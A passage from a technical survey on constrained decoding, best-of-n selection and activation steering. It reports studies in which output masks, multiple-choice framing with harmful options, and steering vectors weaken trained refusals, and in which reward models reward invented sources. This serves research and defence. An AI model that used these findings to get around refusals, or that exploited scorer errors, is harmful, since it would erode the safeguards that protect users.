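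*Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) reports that every open model in the study went from always calling a tool to never calling one under an output mask, and that further training did not bring the calls back. The mechanism predicts this, since training can raise a token's logit but the mask then replaces it with minus infinity. Li and colleagues restored the calls by splitting the work into two passes. The model first uses its tools without a schema, then writes the final reply with the mask applied.

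### Masking distorts the choice among valid outputs

A mask can also change how often each allowed output appears. Suppose the model starts a reply with opening A or opening B, each with probability 50%. It then writes a valid continuation 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. The parser allows both openings because both can lead to valid text, so the program still picks A half the time. It then masks the invalid continuations and finishes with a valid reply that the model would rarely have written.

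Now suppose that the program instead generates complete replies without a mask, throws away the invalid ones and keeps the rest. Of every 100 replies, 5 are valid and start with A, and 45 are valid and start with B. Among the valid replies, A's share is therefore 5/50, or 10%. This second procedure gives the model's own distribution, conditional on validity:

p(y | valid) = p(y) / P(valid), for every valid response y

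*Grammar-aligned decoding* aims for this distribution. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal as preserving ratios, so a valid text that is three times as likely as another under the model should remain three times as likely under the constraint. Step-by-step masking changes these ratios because it chooses an opening without accounting for how much of what follows is valid. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this amplifies low-probability outputs. In the example, masking multiplies the combined probability of A's valid replies by 10 and that of B's by 1.1, whereas exact conditioning doubles both.

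*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar requires any string that starts with 0 to continue with 0s. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so each should appear 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

To get the exact distribution token by token, a decoder would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would finish with a valid output. This is the guided-decoding solution from the previous section, with exp(r/β) replaced by 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, and it's equally hard to compute. *GrammarRL* (2026), which trains a model with the grammar active, describes exact computation as generally impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations. *The Format Tax* (Lee,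 D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) traces grammar-aligned decoding to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, which approximates the distribution by repeated sampling. Later methods use other sampling schemes.

Exact conditioning also has the smallest KL divergence from the original policy of any distribution that never gives an invalid response. The divergence equals −log P(valid), which is about 0.01 if 99% of the model's outputs are already valid and 2.3 if only 10% are, as in the refusal example.

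Even so, grammar-aligned decoding would not bring back the lost refusals. The model in that example declines in 20% of its JSON replies, so sampling exactly from its distribution over valid JSON would also give a 20% refusal rate. Grammar-aligned decoding corrects the relative probabilities of valid outputs, but it cannot produce a response that the grammar excludes.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

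Researchers have studied the side effects of constrained decoding mostly by measuring accuracy on reasoning problems. In 2024 Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside a format such as JSON. Many later papers attributed the drop to the mask and tried to correct its distortions.

Lee and colleagues tested that explanation by separating the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in four formats, with and without a mask. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and the mask accounted for only 1.6. The effect was statistically significant in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the loss was already present without the mask. Letting the model reason freely and format its answer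 afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, which suggests that training can remove this loss.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that a mask does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof is short. Let Zₜ be the probability that the model gives to all permitted tokens at step t. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by Zₜ, so a valid answer y* ends up with probability

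p_mask(y*) = p(y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the answer's probability rises or stays the same. Similarly, under greedy decoding, if the model's top choices already form a valid, correct answer, the mask changes none of them. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer.

In experiments on eleven open models, masking generally maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and format were the same. Many of the largest gains came from the scoring rule, which counted an answer as wrong if it did not follow the required format exactly. For example, a correct JSON answer inside a Markdown code block scored zero. The table shows results for four models that had to reason within JSON on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The third column divides the second by the first.

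| Model | Valid format, no mask | Correct, no mask | Correct among valid, no mask | Correct with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |

The last two columns nearly match. The mask evidently made more answers readable, and the models solved those problems about as often as the others. Lee and colleagues searched for the answer even when the format was broken, so most of this gain would not have shown up in their results. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reasoning inside JSON lowered scores. With a mask in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 71.8% when it reasoned within the JSON and 77.8% when it reasoned in prose and then wrote its answer as JSON.

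A third comparison, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), contradicts them. The paper reports that on 200 GSM8K problems, asking for JSON lowered accuracy only slightly or even raised it, while enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in GPT-OSS-20B and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. In one extreme case that Lee and colleagues found, asking GPT-5.4-nano for XML lowered its mathematics score by 2.7 points, but with enforcement the loss was 59.4 points. An average loss of 1.6 points therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss for a particular model and grammar.

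### Grammars that omit familiar forms

Large losses are easier to explain when a grammar excludes something the model usually writes. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) examined this in programming, beginning with a published tool that checks TypeScript code for syntax and type errors at every token. Although the tool prevents many errors, models usually solved more problems without it. On the HumanEval benchmark at temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5-32B passed the tests on 82.3% of attempts without the tool's mask and 72.3% with it.

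The tool rejects some legal TypeScript, including calls to functions defined later in the program. Without the mask, the model wrote one solution that called isPalindrome before defining it. With the mask on, the tool blocked that name partway through, and the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests something else, so the program was valid but wrong.

For a cleaner test, the researchers used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and wrote a complete grammar and versions with one feature missing. The complete grammar raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% and left Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B unchanged at 62.5%. When the grammar forbade the optional space before the equals sign, which most TOML files contain, Gemma fell to 28.6% and the 80B model to 1.9%, a relative loss of 97%. Qwen2.5-32B slipped only from 41.3% to 39.7%. Forbidding comments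 or one style of key had no harmful effect on any of the three models.

The 97% figure partly reflects the experiment's limits of 60 seconds and 512 tokens. About 97% of the 80B model's attempts hit one of these limits, usually the time limit, and a faster system might have completed some of the files correctly. The result still shows that a mask can do great damage by blocking a single character that doesn't affect the file's meaning. Biagiola and colleagues also found that training can adapt a model to a restrictive checker. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-32B for writing programs that the TypeScript tool accepts, the gap on HumanEval shrank from 10.0 points to 4.4.

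A mask does less damage when the model has a natural substitute for the forbidden output. In a small test of film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label each review "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only synonyms such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The models mostly kept their ability to classify the reviews, with accuracy falling by 6 to 9 points and the best model still scoring 85.8%.

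A list of permitted answers can also direct a model towards the wrong one. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, had Qwen3-8B answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again, up to five times. It either wrote the diagnosis freely or was required by a mask to choose one of five error types and add a rule for correcting it. Accuracy on 100 questions was 50% with free diagnosis and 38% with the mask. In 96 of the first 100 masked diagnoses, the model chose "formatting mismatch", and for 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt.

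This is weak evidence that the mask itself caused the loss. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and Zhou selected the questions partly by whether the free version had solved them in an earlier run, which could favour that version. The masked version also had different instructions. A model given the same five options without a mask might have blamed formatting just as often.

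### Declining when the grammar permits it

Janghoon Lee avoided the last of these problems in a study of tool choice. A model should call no tool when none suits the request, but a grammar that permits only tool names makes this impossible. Lee therefore included "None" in the grammar and tested whether a mask would still make models decline less often.

The test used 200 user requests from a benchmark called MetaTool. Each came in one version with a suitable tool among ten candidates and another without. Three small Qwen3 models answered in English and Korean, under three conditions with exactly the same prompt:

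- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **Short:** generation stopped at the end of the first line.
- **Masked:** generation stopped at the end of the first line, and the grammar permitted only the ten names and "None".

A grammar determines both what the output contains and where it ends. Comparing the free and masked conditions would combine the two effects, and the short condition separates them. The table shows how often the models correctly declined when no tool was suitable, with the effects in percentage points.

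| Model and language | Free | Short | Masked | Effect of stopping early | Effect of the mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
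| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

The total effect was a clear loss in four of the six cases and a clear gain in none. In the second row, the total of −0.5 is the sum of two large, opposite effects. Stopping early left many answers unreadable, and the mask made them readable again. Across the study, the mask turned 698 wrong answers from the short condition into correct refusals to call a tool, and 545 of those had been unreadable.

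The mask made models between 10 and 63 points better than free generation at choosing a tool when one was suitable. Together with the losses in the table, which occur when the model should decline, this suggests that the mask makes models more likely to name a tool whether or not they should.

A mask can cause such a shift even though it permits "None". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of starting with "None", a 30% chance of starting a sentence that ends with "None", and a 40% chance of naming a tool. Without the mask, it declines 60% of the time. The grammar forbids the full-sentence refusals, and rescaling the remaining probabilities lowers the refusal rate to 30/70, or about 43%.

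Lee measured how much probability the mask removes by calculating the chance that the unmasked model would begin with a forbidden token. In the two larger models, the mask turned correct refusals into tool calls more often when it removed more probability. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. In an exploratory analysis, the mask had little effect until it removed roughly half of the probability.

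These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Lee also presented the prompts as plain text to continue, rather than in the chat format their developers document. Without a mask, the two larger models declined more accurately in the chat format, so the losses might differ in a real product. The prompts without a suitable tool contained two examples with the answer "None", so some of the tendency to decline came from the prompt rather than from training.

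### Constraints that exist only in the prompt

Models can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when the prompt offers a limited set of options, even if the decoder doesn't restrict them to those options. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, tested 14 models on 300 harmful questions in Chinese and English. They asked each question in open-ended form and as a multiple-choice question with four harmful options. The models could still refuse in prose. A reply counted as harmful if it helped with the request or endorsed one of the options, but a reply that gave only an option's letter did not count.

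On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate rose from 1.0% with open questions to 31.0% with multiple choice, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 remained at 1.7% and 5.7%. On a stricter measure that required usable detail, the average across models rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

The harmful options appear to matter more than the request to choose. When the researchers removed the options but still asked for an answer and an explanation, GPT-4o's rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7%. When they replaced the options with harmless ones, four models gave detailed harmful replies at most 2.0% of the time. The models also retained some tendency to refuse. Many refused more often when a multiple-choice prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, and Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance fell from 78.0% to 6.0%.

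Unlike a mask, a prompt still lets the model refuse outside the listed options. Adding "I refuse to answer" as a fifth option lets the model refuse within the format. On the English questions, this reduced harmful compliance from 34.3% to 1.3% in GPT-4o, from 66.0% to 1.0% in Qwen3-Max and from 96.7% to 6.7% in DeepSeek-V3.2. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

Under a mask, a refusal option preserves a model's refusals only if the model chooses that option. When the prompt listed the five options but no mask enforced them, the Llama model chose the refusal option in 2.0% of cases and refused in its own words in another 33.3%. Chen and colleagues did not test a mask, but one that permitted only the five options would have blocked the refusals in the model's own words. If the other replies kept their proportions, the refusal rate would drop from 35.3% to 2.0/(2.0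 + 64.7), or about 3%.

Training can teach a model to refuse within a format. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless questions in the same format. They added the harmless questions because a first attempt without them made the model refuse ordinary multiple-choice questions too. On 60 new harmful questions in Chinese, compliance fell from 65.0% to 0.0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. With only 60 harmful questions, the result is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 5%.

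## How much does best-of-n selection add to a trained model?

Best-of-n selection uses a scorer to choose among n finished responses, whereas masks and guided decoding change a response while the model is writing it. A rejection filter is similar to best-of-n selection, but it uses a pass-or-fail check instead of a scorer and keeps sampling until a response passes or it reaches a limit. For example, a coding assistant might run every program it writes against a set of tests and show the user only one that passes.

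### Selection amplifies what the model already writes

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how selection changes the policy. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns response y with probability

πₙ(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula subtracts the chance that every draw scores below y from the chance that no draw scores above it.

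Selection therefore never makes a response more than n times as likely. A response with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has at most a 16-in-a-million chance under best-of-16, even if the scorer ranks it above all others. Preference training can change probabilities much more. In the earlier example, where 80% of raters agreed and β was 0.1, it multiplied the odds between two responses by about a million.

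Selection therefore also keeps the policy fairly close to where it started:

KL(πₙ ‖ π) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16, the bound is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Even at n = 1,000, it is only 5.9 nats.

Many papers had treated this bound as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disprove that with a model that has only two responses, both equally likely. The worse response is selected only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly exact when any given response is unlikely to appear among the n draws, as in long free text. It overstates the divergence when the best response is already common.

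If each draw passes a rejection filter with probability p, at least one of n draws passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With enough draws, the filter gives the exact conditional distribution that grammar-aligned decoding is meant to produce.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time and the scorer always ranks an answer above a refusal. Best-of-16 returns a refusal only if all 16 draws are refusals, so it refuses 0.9¹⁶ = 18.5% of the time. If the model instead refuses 99.99% of the time, best-of-16 still refuses 99.8% of the time. Two models with similar refusal rates on single draws can therefore have very different refusal rates under selection.

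### More draws can reverse the benefit of training

Training usually raises the average quality of a single response, but best-of-n selection depends on the chance that at least one of several responses is good. Training can raise the average while lowering that chance, as an invented example with two maths problems shows. An untrained model solves each problem in 30% of its attempts, while a trained model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. The scorer always recognises a correct solution.

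| Draws (n) | Untrained model | Trained model | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% | +15.0 points |
| 2 | 51.0% | 49.5% | −1.5 points |
| 4 | 76.0% | 50.0% | −26.0 points |
| 8 | 94.2% | 50.0% | −44.2 points |

The untrained model's entry at n = 8 is 1 − 0.7⁸. The trained model's entry is the average of zero and almost 100% (1 − 0.1⁸). Selection adds 64 points to the untrained model and 5 to the trained one, so the interaction is −59 points. The benefit of training is gone with two draws and becomes a large loss with more.

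Researchers call the success rate in this example *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Selection can do no better than this, and a real scorer may do worse. Majority voting, for instance, returns the most common answer. If the untrained model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes majority voting more likely to return the wrong answer.

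### An early combination brought little gain

*WebGPT* (2021) reports an early test of training and selection together. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations of answering questions with a text-based web browser, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, and separately to pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 sampled answers.

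At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the demonstration-trained model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the reinforcement-trained model to one from the demonstration-trained model 58% of the time. Selecting among the reinforcement-trained model's answers worked little better than selecting among the demonstration-trained model's. If the two gains had been independent, their odds would have multiplied to about 2.9 to 1 (1.4 × 2.1), and raters would have preferred the combination to a single demonstration-trained answer roughly 75% of the time. The developers left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluation.

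The developers suggested two reasons for the missing gain. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers, which leaves selection with less to choose from. Both methods also optimise the same reward model, so they may exploit the same errors. The developers tested neither explanation, but later researchers have studied both effects.

### Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers

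Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems with images. The reinforcement-trained models did better with one sample, but the base mathematics models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples.

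Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a model that tries many answers may hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. The untrained model found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed a similar trend. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

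This loss of variety starts during training, even on the questions the model is trained on. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many training questions a model had solved at least once as training went on, and compared this with the number the untrained model solved with the same number of samples. The model in training had solved more questions at first but later fell behind the untrained model.

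Song and colleagues found that the trained model gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than it had before training. This is surprising because a question with no correct samples gives the model nothing to learn from, so its answers to that question should change only if training on other questions affects them. Concentrating on particular answers to solved questions had evidently made the model's answers to unsolved ones less varied too.

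Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why the concentration occurs. The usual reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any other, so a model earns the same reward whether it uses one correct method or ten. Which correct methods it comes to favor depends on chance, because training reinforces the responses that the model happens to sample. It samples common methods more often, so the gap between a common method and a rare one tends to grow with every update. Once a method becomes rare enough, it hardly ever appears in the training samples. With eight samples per problem, a method that the model uses 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of batches.

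Relying on one correct method does no harm on the problem being practised, but it does when another problem needs a different method. Preference training can also make a model rely too much on one method. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model whose preferred geometry solutions use classical constructions 60% of the time and coordinates 40% of the time. After training sharpens that preference, the model may repeatedly try constructions on a problem that only coordinates can solve.

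One form of preference training rewards variety separately from closeness to the reference model. On the hardest GSM8K problems, its best-of-128 accuracy was 10% above that of ordinary DPO and 4% above that of DPO with a higher sampling temperature. It needed 84 samples to match what DPO achieved with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the model's preferred approach usually works.

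Other researchers have changed how reinforcement learning rewards answers. Song and colleagues either add a bonus for answers the model has rarely given or penalise answers repeated within a batch. In tests on competition mathematics, both methods generally improved accuracy with one sample and with 32. Lochab and colleagues reward correct solutions more when they are underrepresented. This raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to 10 points, though 10 points is only three problems on this 30-problem test.

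*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the idea that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a base model can do. The method first draws many samples to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. It then adds teacher guidance on those problems and uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models improved at both pass@1 and pass@256.

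This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's outputs, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, can add new ways of reasoning. The teacher's guidance may do the same here. The narrowing results from particular training recipes, so a developer who expects to draw many samples can choose a different one.

### A shared reward model has its errors exploited twice

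Selection helps only if the responses vary and the scorer ranks the better ones higher. A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement, so when a developer uses the same one for training and selection, selection favours the same mistakes that training did. The earlier result that training and decoding rewards add applies equally to the reward model's errors.

A hypothetical research assistant can give three kinds of reply. The reward model gives 2 points to a sound answer and 1 to a vague one. It mistakenly gives 3 to an answer with impressive but made-up sources. Training multiplies the relative probability of a reply by 5 for every point.

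| | Invented sources | Sound answer | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| Training only | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| Best-of-16 only | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Training, then best-of-16 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

Training and best-of-16 selection each make the assistant more useful on their own. Together they make it worse than the reference model, because after training, nearly every batch of 16 contains an answer with invented sources, a previously rare error that the scorer fails to penalize. If a second scorer ranked such answers last, best-of-16 from the trained model would almost always return a sound answer.

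Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separately measured the damage from optimising too hard with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning. Human ratings were too expensive for so many comparisons, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and had the large one grade the results. With both methods, the grade rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

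With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the grades:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the grade peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

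Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. The same divergence can therefore reflect very different amounts of optimisation, so a developer can't add the two methods' divergences to work out how much more optimisation is safe. The methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak grade. Best-of-n had done better in the WebGPT experiments. WebGPT's developers noted that they had trained their reward model mostly on answers from the demonstration-trained policy and from best-of-n, which may have made it more reliable for selection.

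How much optimisation a reward model can withstand depends on how much it has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling for an idealised case in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the reference policy is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At first, how far the policy has moved limits the gain. Best-of-16, for example, has a divergence of at most 1.84 nats, so it can gain no more than 1.92σ. Beyond a certain point, how much the comparisons can reveal about quality limits the gain, and moving the policy further only creates more opportunity for error.

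The ceiling applies to any procedure that learns about quality only from those M comparisons, so adding selection after training cannot raise it if both use the same data. More data raises the ceiling slowly, because the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

In experiments over that range, which selected from up to 8,192 responses, this square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable grade for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better, but the square-root formula fitted significantly better for larger reward models. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57.1%. The experiments tested a single round of optimisation at a time, so the evidence for training followed by selection comes only from the theorem.

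Developers can reduce the damage without collecting more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues point to work up to 2025 on scoring uncertain responses pessimistically or combining several reward models. Both methods make it less likely that one model's mistake determines the outcome.

### Training a model for later selection

Most training rewards a model as if users would see a single response. That is the wrong target if the developer knows the product will choose among several. Suppose one policy always writes responses better than 70% of the reference model's. Another writes responses better than 40% of them four times in five, and better than 99% the rest of the time. The first policy has the higher average, 70 against 52. But eight draws from the second include at least one response at the 99% level 83% of the time, so it's the better choice for best-of-8.

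*InfAlign* (2024) describes a way of training for the policy that users will actually meet. The objective is the *inference-time win rate*: apply the chosen decoding procedure to both the trained model and the base model, and count how often the trained model's final response wins. A KL penalty still limits how far training moves the policy. The method has three steps:

1. Calibrate the reward model's scores for each prompt against responses sampled from the reference model.
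2. Transform the calibrated scores to suit the decoding procedure.
3. Run ordinary KL-penalised training on the transformed scores.

The second step accounts for selection. In the example above, a suitable transformation would give extra weight to the highest scores, so training would favour the policy with occasional excellent responses. Some existing methods are special cases of this approach with particular transformations, including methods that train a model to imitate its own best-of-n output.

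Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train for variety more directly in *Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO). Many tasks have rewards with several parts, such as the separate tests that a program must pass. Ordinary training combines the parts into one number with fixed weights. VPO has the model write three answers in a single output, so it can make each answer differ from the ones before. VPO then draws 100 random sets of weights, takes the highest score among the three answers under each set, and rewards the whole output with the average of those scores.

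Suppose a task has two parts. Answer A scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, answer B scores 0 and 1, and answer C scores 0.6 on both. If the parts are weighted equally, C is the best single answer, and ordinary training would produce it every time. Under VPO, three copies of C score 0.6 whatever the weights, while a set containing A, B and C scores 0.76 on average, because A or B scores higher than C whenever one part has much more weight than the other.

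Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested VPO on four tasks. In MuSiQue, the model answers questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In Maze, it plans a route that collects items and avoids lava. In EUREQA, it identifies a chain of hidden entities, and in ToolRL, it has to make correct tool calls. They compared VPO with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rates each response against others for the same prompt, and with max@k training, which directly rewards the best of several separate responses. Each cell shows the average score, from 0 to 1, of the best of 3 responses, then the best of 30.

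| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.310 → 0.423 | 0.711 → 0.728 | 0.757 → 0.802 | 0.742 → 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.341 → 0.714 | 0.432 → 0.432 | 0.526 → 0.577 | 0.512 → 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.081 → 0.153 | 0.212 → 0.236 | 0.206 → 0.237 | 0.213 → 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.112 → 0.123 | 0.921 → 0.925 | 0.940 → 0.954 | 0.897 → 0.952 |

Maze closely resembles the two-problem example. After GRPO, the model gave nearly the same route every time, and extra draws added nothing. By the 30th draw, the untrained model had overtaken every trained model, including the one trained with VPO. On the other three tasks, training added an ability that 30 draws from the untrained model could not replace, so the loss of variety made selection less useful but did not make training harmful overall.

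These scores apply when the program picks the best response with the same measure that grades it. A product that used a flawed reward model to pick responses would gain less. The researchers also trained each method only once per task, so small differences, such as the one between VPO and max@k on ToolRL, are uninformative.

Counts of distinct responses on MuSiQue support the variety explanation. For the untrained model, 45.4% of groups of three responses contained at least two with different scores on the parts of the task. GRPO reduced this to 10.8%, and VPO raised it to 85.3%. In separate runs, raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 increased GRPO's best-of-30 score from 0.767 to 0.788, still below the 0.847 that VPO scored at 0.7.

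In the same runs, a single response was worse after VPO, averaging about 0.66 compared with about 0.74 after GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO was also better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. The researchers then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises promising programs, on 32 of the hardest problems, which neither model had solved in 30 attempts. VPO kept finding new solutions over 200 rounds, while GRPO stopped improving early.

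VPO has no such advantage when the parts of the reward nearly always agree. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, the researchers scored responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and these scores rose and fell together. VPO's average for a single response was 0.700, the same as the untrained model's and below GRPO's 0.741. With 50 draws it reached 0.776, just below GRPO's 0.779.

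## Does activation steering leave trained refusals intact?

Unlike the controls covered so far, activation steering acts inside the network, where the model also computes whether a request is harmful. A vector meant to change a model's tone or format can therefore change its refusals. In the experiments so far, steering usually left most refusals intact, but steered models' rate of compliance with harmful requests ranged from under 5% to about 40%.

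### How a steering vector is built and added

Steering replaces a token's activations h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The same addition usually applies at every token. If α is too large, the model writes nonsense, so researchers often set it relative to the typical length of h.

Like the refusal direction, v is usually a difference of means. For a trait such as sycophancy, researchers collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. They run the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and average the differences at the letter:

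v = average of [h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, answer without it)]

The two prompts differ only in their last letter, so most of what they share cancels out. For an output format, researchers can compare the same requests with and without an instruction such as "reply in JSON".

A *sparse autoencoder* supplies steering vectors without paired prompts. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it by the kind of text that activates it.

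Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe a simple way for a vector built for one trait to affect another. Suppose the later layers trigger a refusal whenever a harmfulness score, w · h, exceeds a threshold. Steering changes that score:

w · h′ = w · h + α(w · v)

The refusal score stays the same only if the steering vector v is perpendicular to w. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a vector for cheerfulness lowers every score by 2. The model still refuses a blatantly harmful request that scored 9, but it now answers a harmful request that scored 5. It also answers a harmless request that scored 4.5, which it used to refuse by mistake. In a real network, the layers after the steered one aren't linear, so even a perpendicular vector can affect whether the model refuses.

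### Random directions remove a few refusals

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how steering with random vectors affects refusals. They added each of 1,000 random directions at the middle layer while the models responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Another model judged the replies, counting incoherent text as safe. The average harmful compliance rate rose from 0% without steering to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

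The paper summarises the increase as 1% to 13%, depending on the model and prompt. In Llama, the rate was 13% for requests about fraud but 0.1% each for sexual content and economic harm. The steering was mild and lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. People checked 100 of the replies the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with 94 of the labels.

The study did not include models without refusal training. But Qi and colleagues found that base models answer most harmful requests, so compliance below 5% suggests that random steering at this strength leaves most of the effect of refusal training in place.

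Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, and the average rate was again 4.6%. The features acted at a later layer, where random vectors do less damage. In a test on a single request, with both applied at the same layer and strength, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did.

Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features produced at least one harmful answer. Of the 1,000, 353 produced at least five, and the worst produced 35. The most disruptive features represented harmless concepts such as modal verbs. A feature that weakened refusals in one category of harm often had little effect in the others, so a developer cannot show that a vector is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests.

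Still, some features were riskier than others. Eighteen percent of them left all 100 refusals intact. If every feature had had the same chance of breaking a given refusal, and each outcome had been independent, no more than about 1% would have done so.

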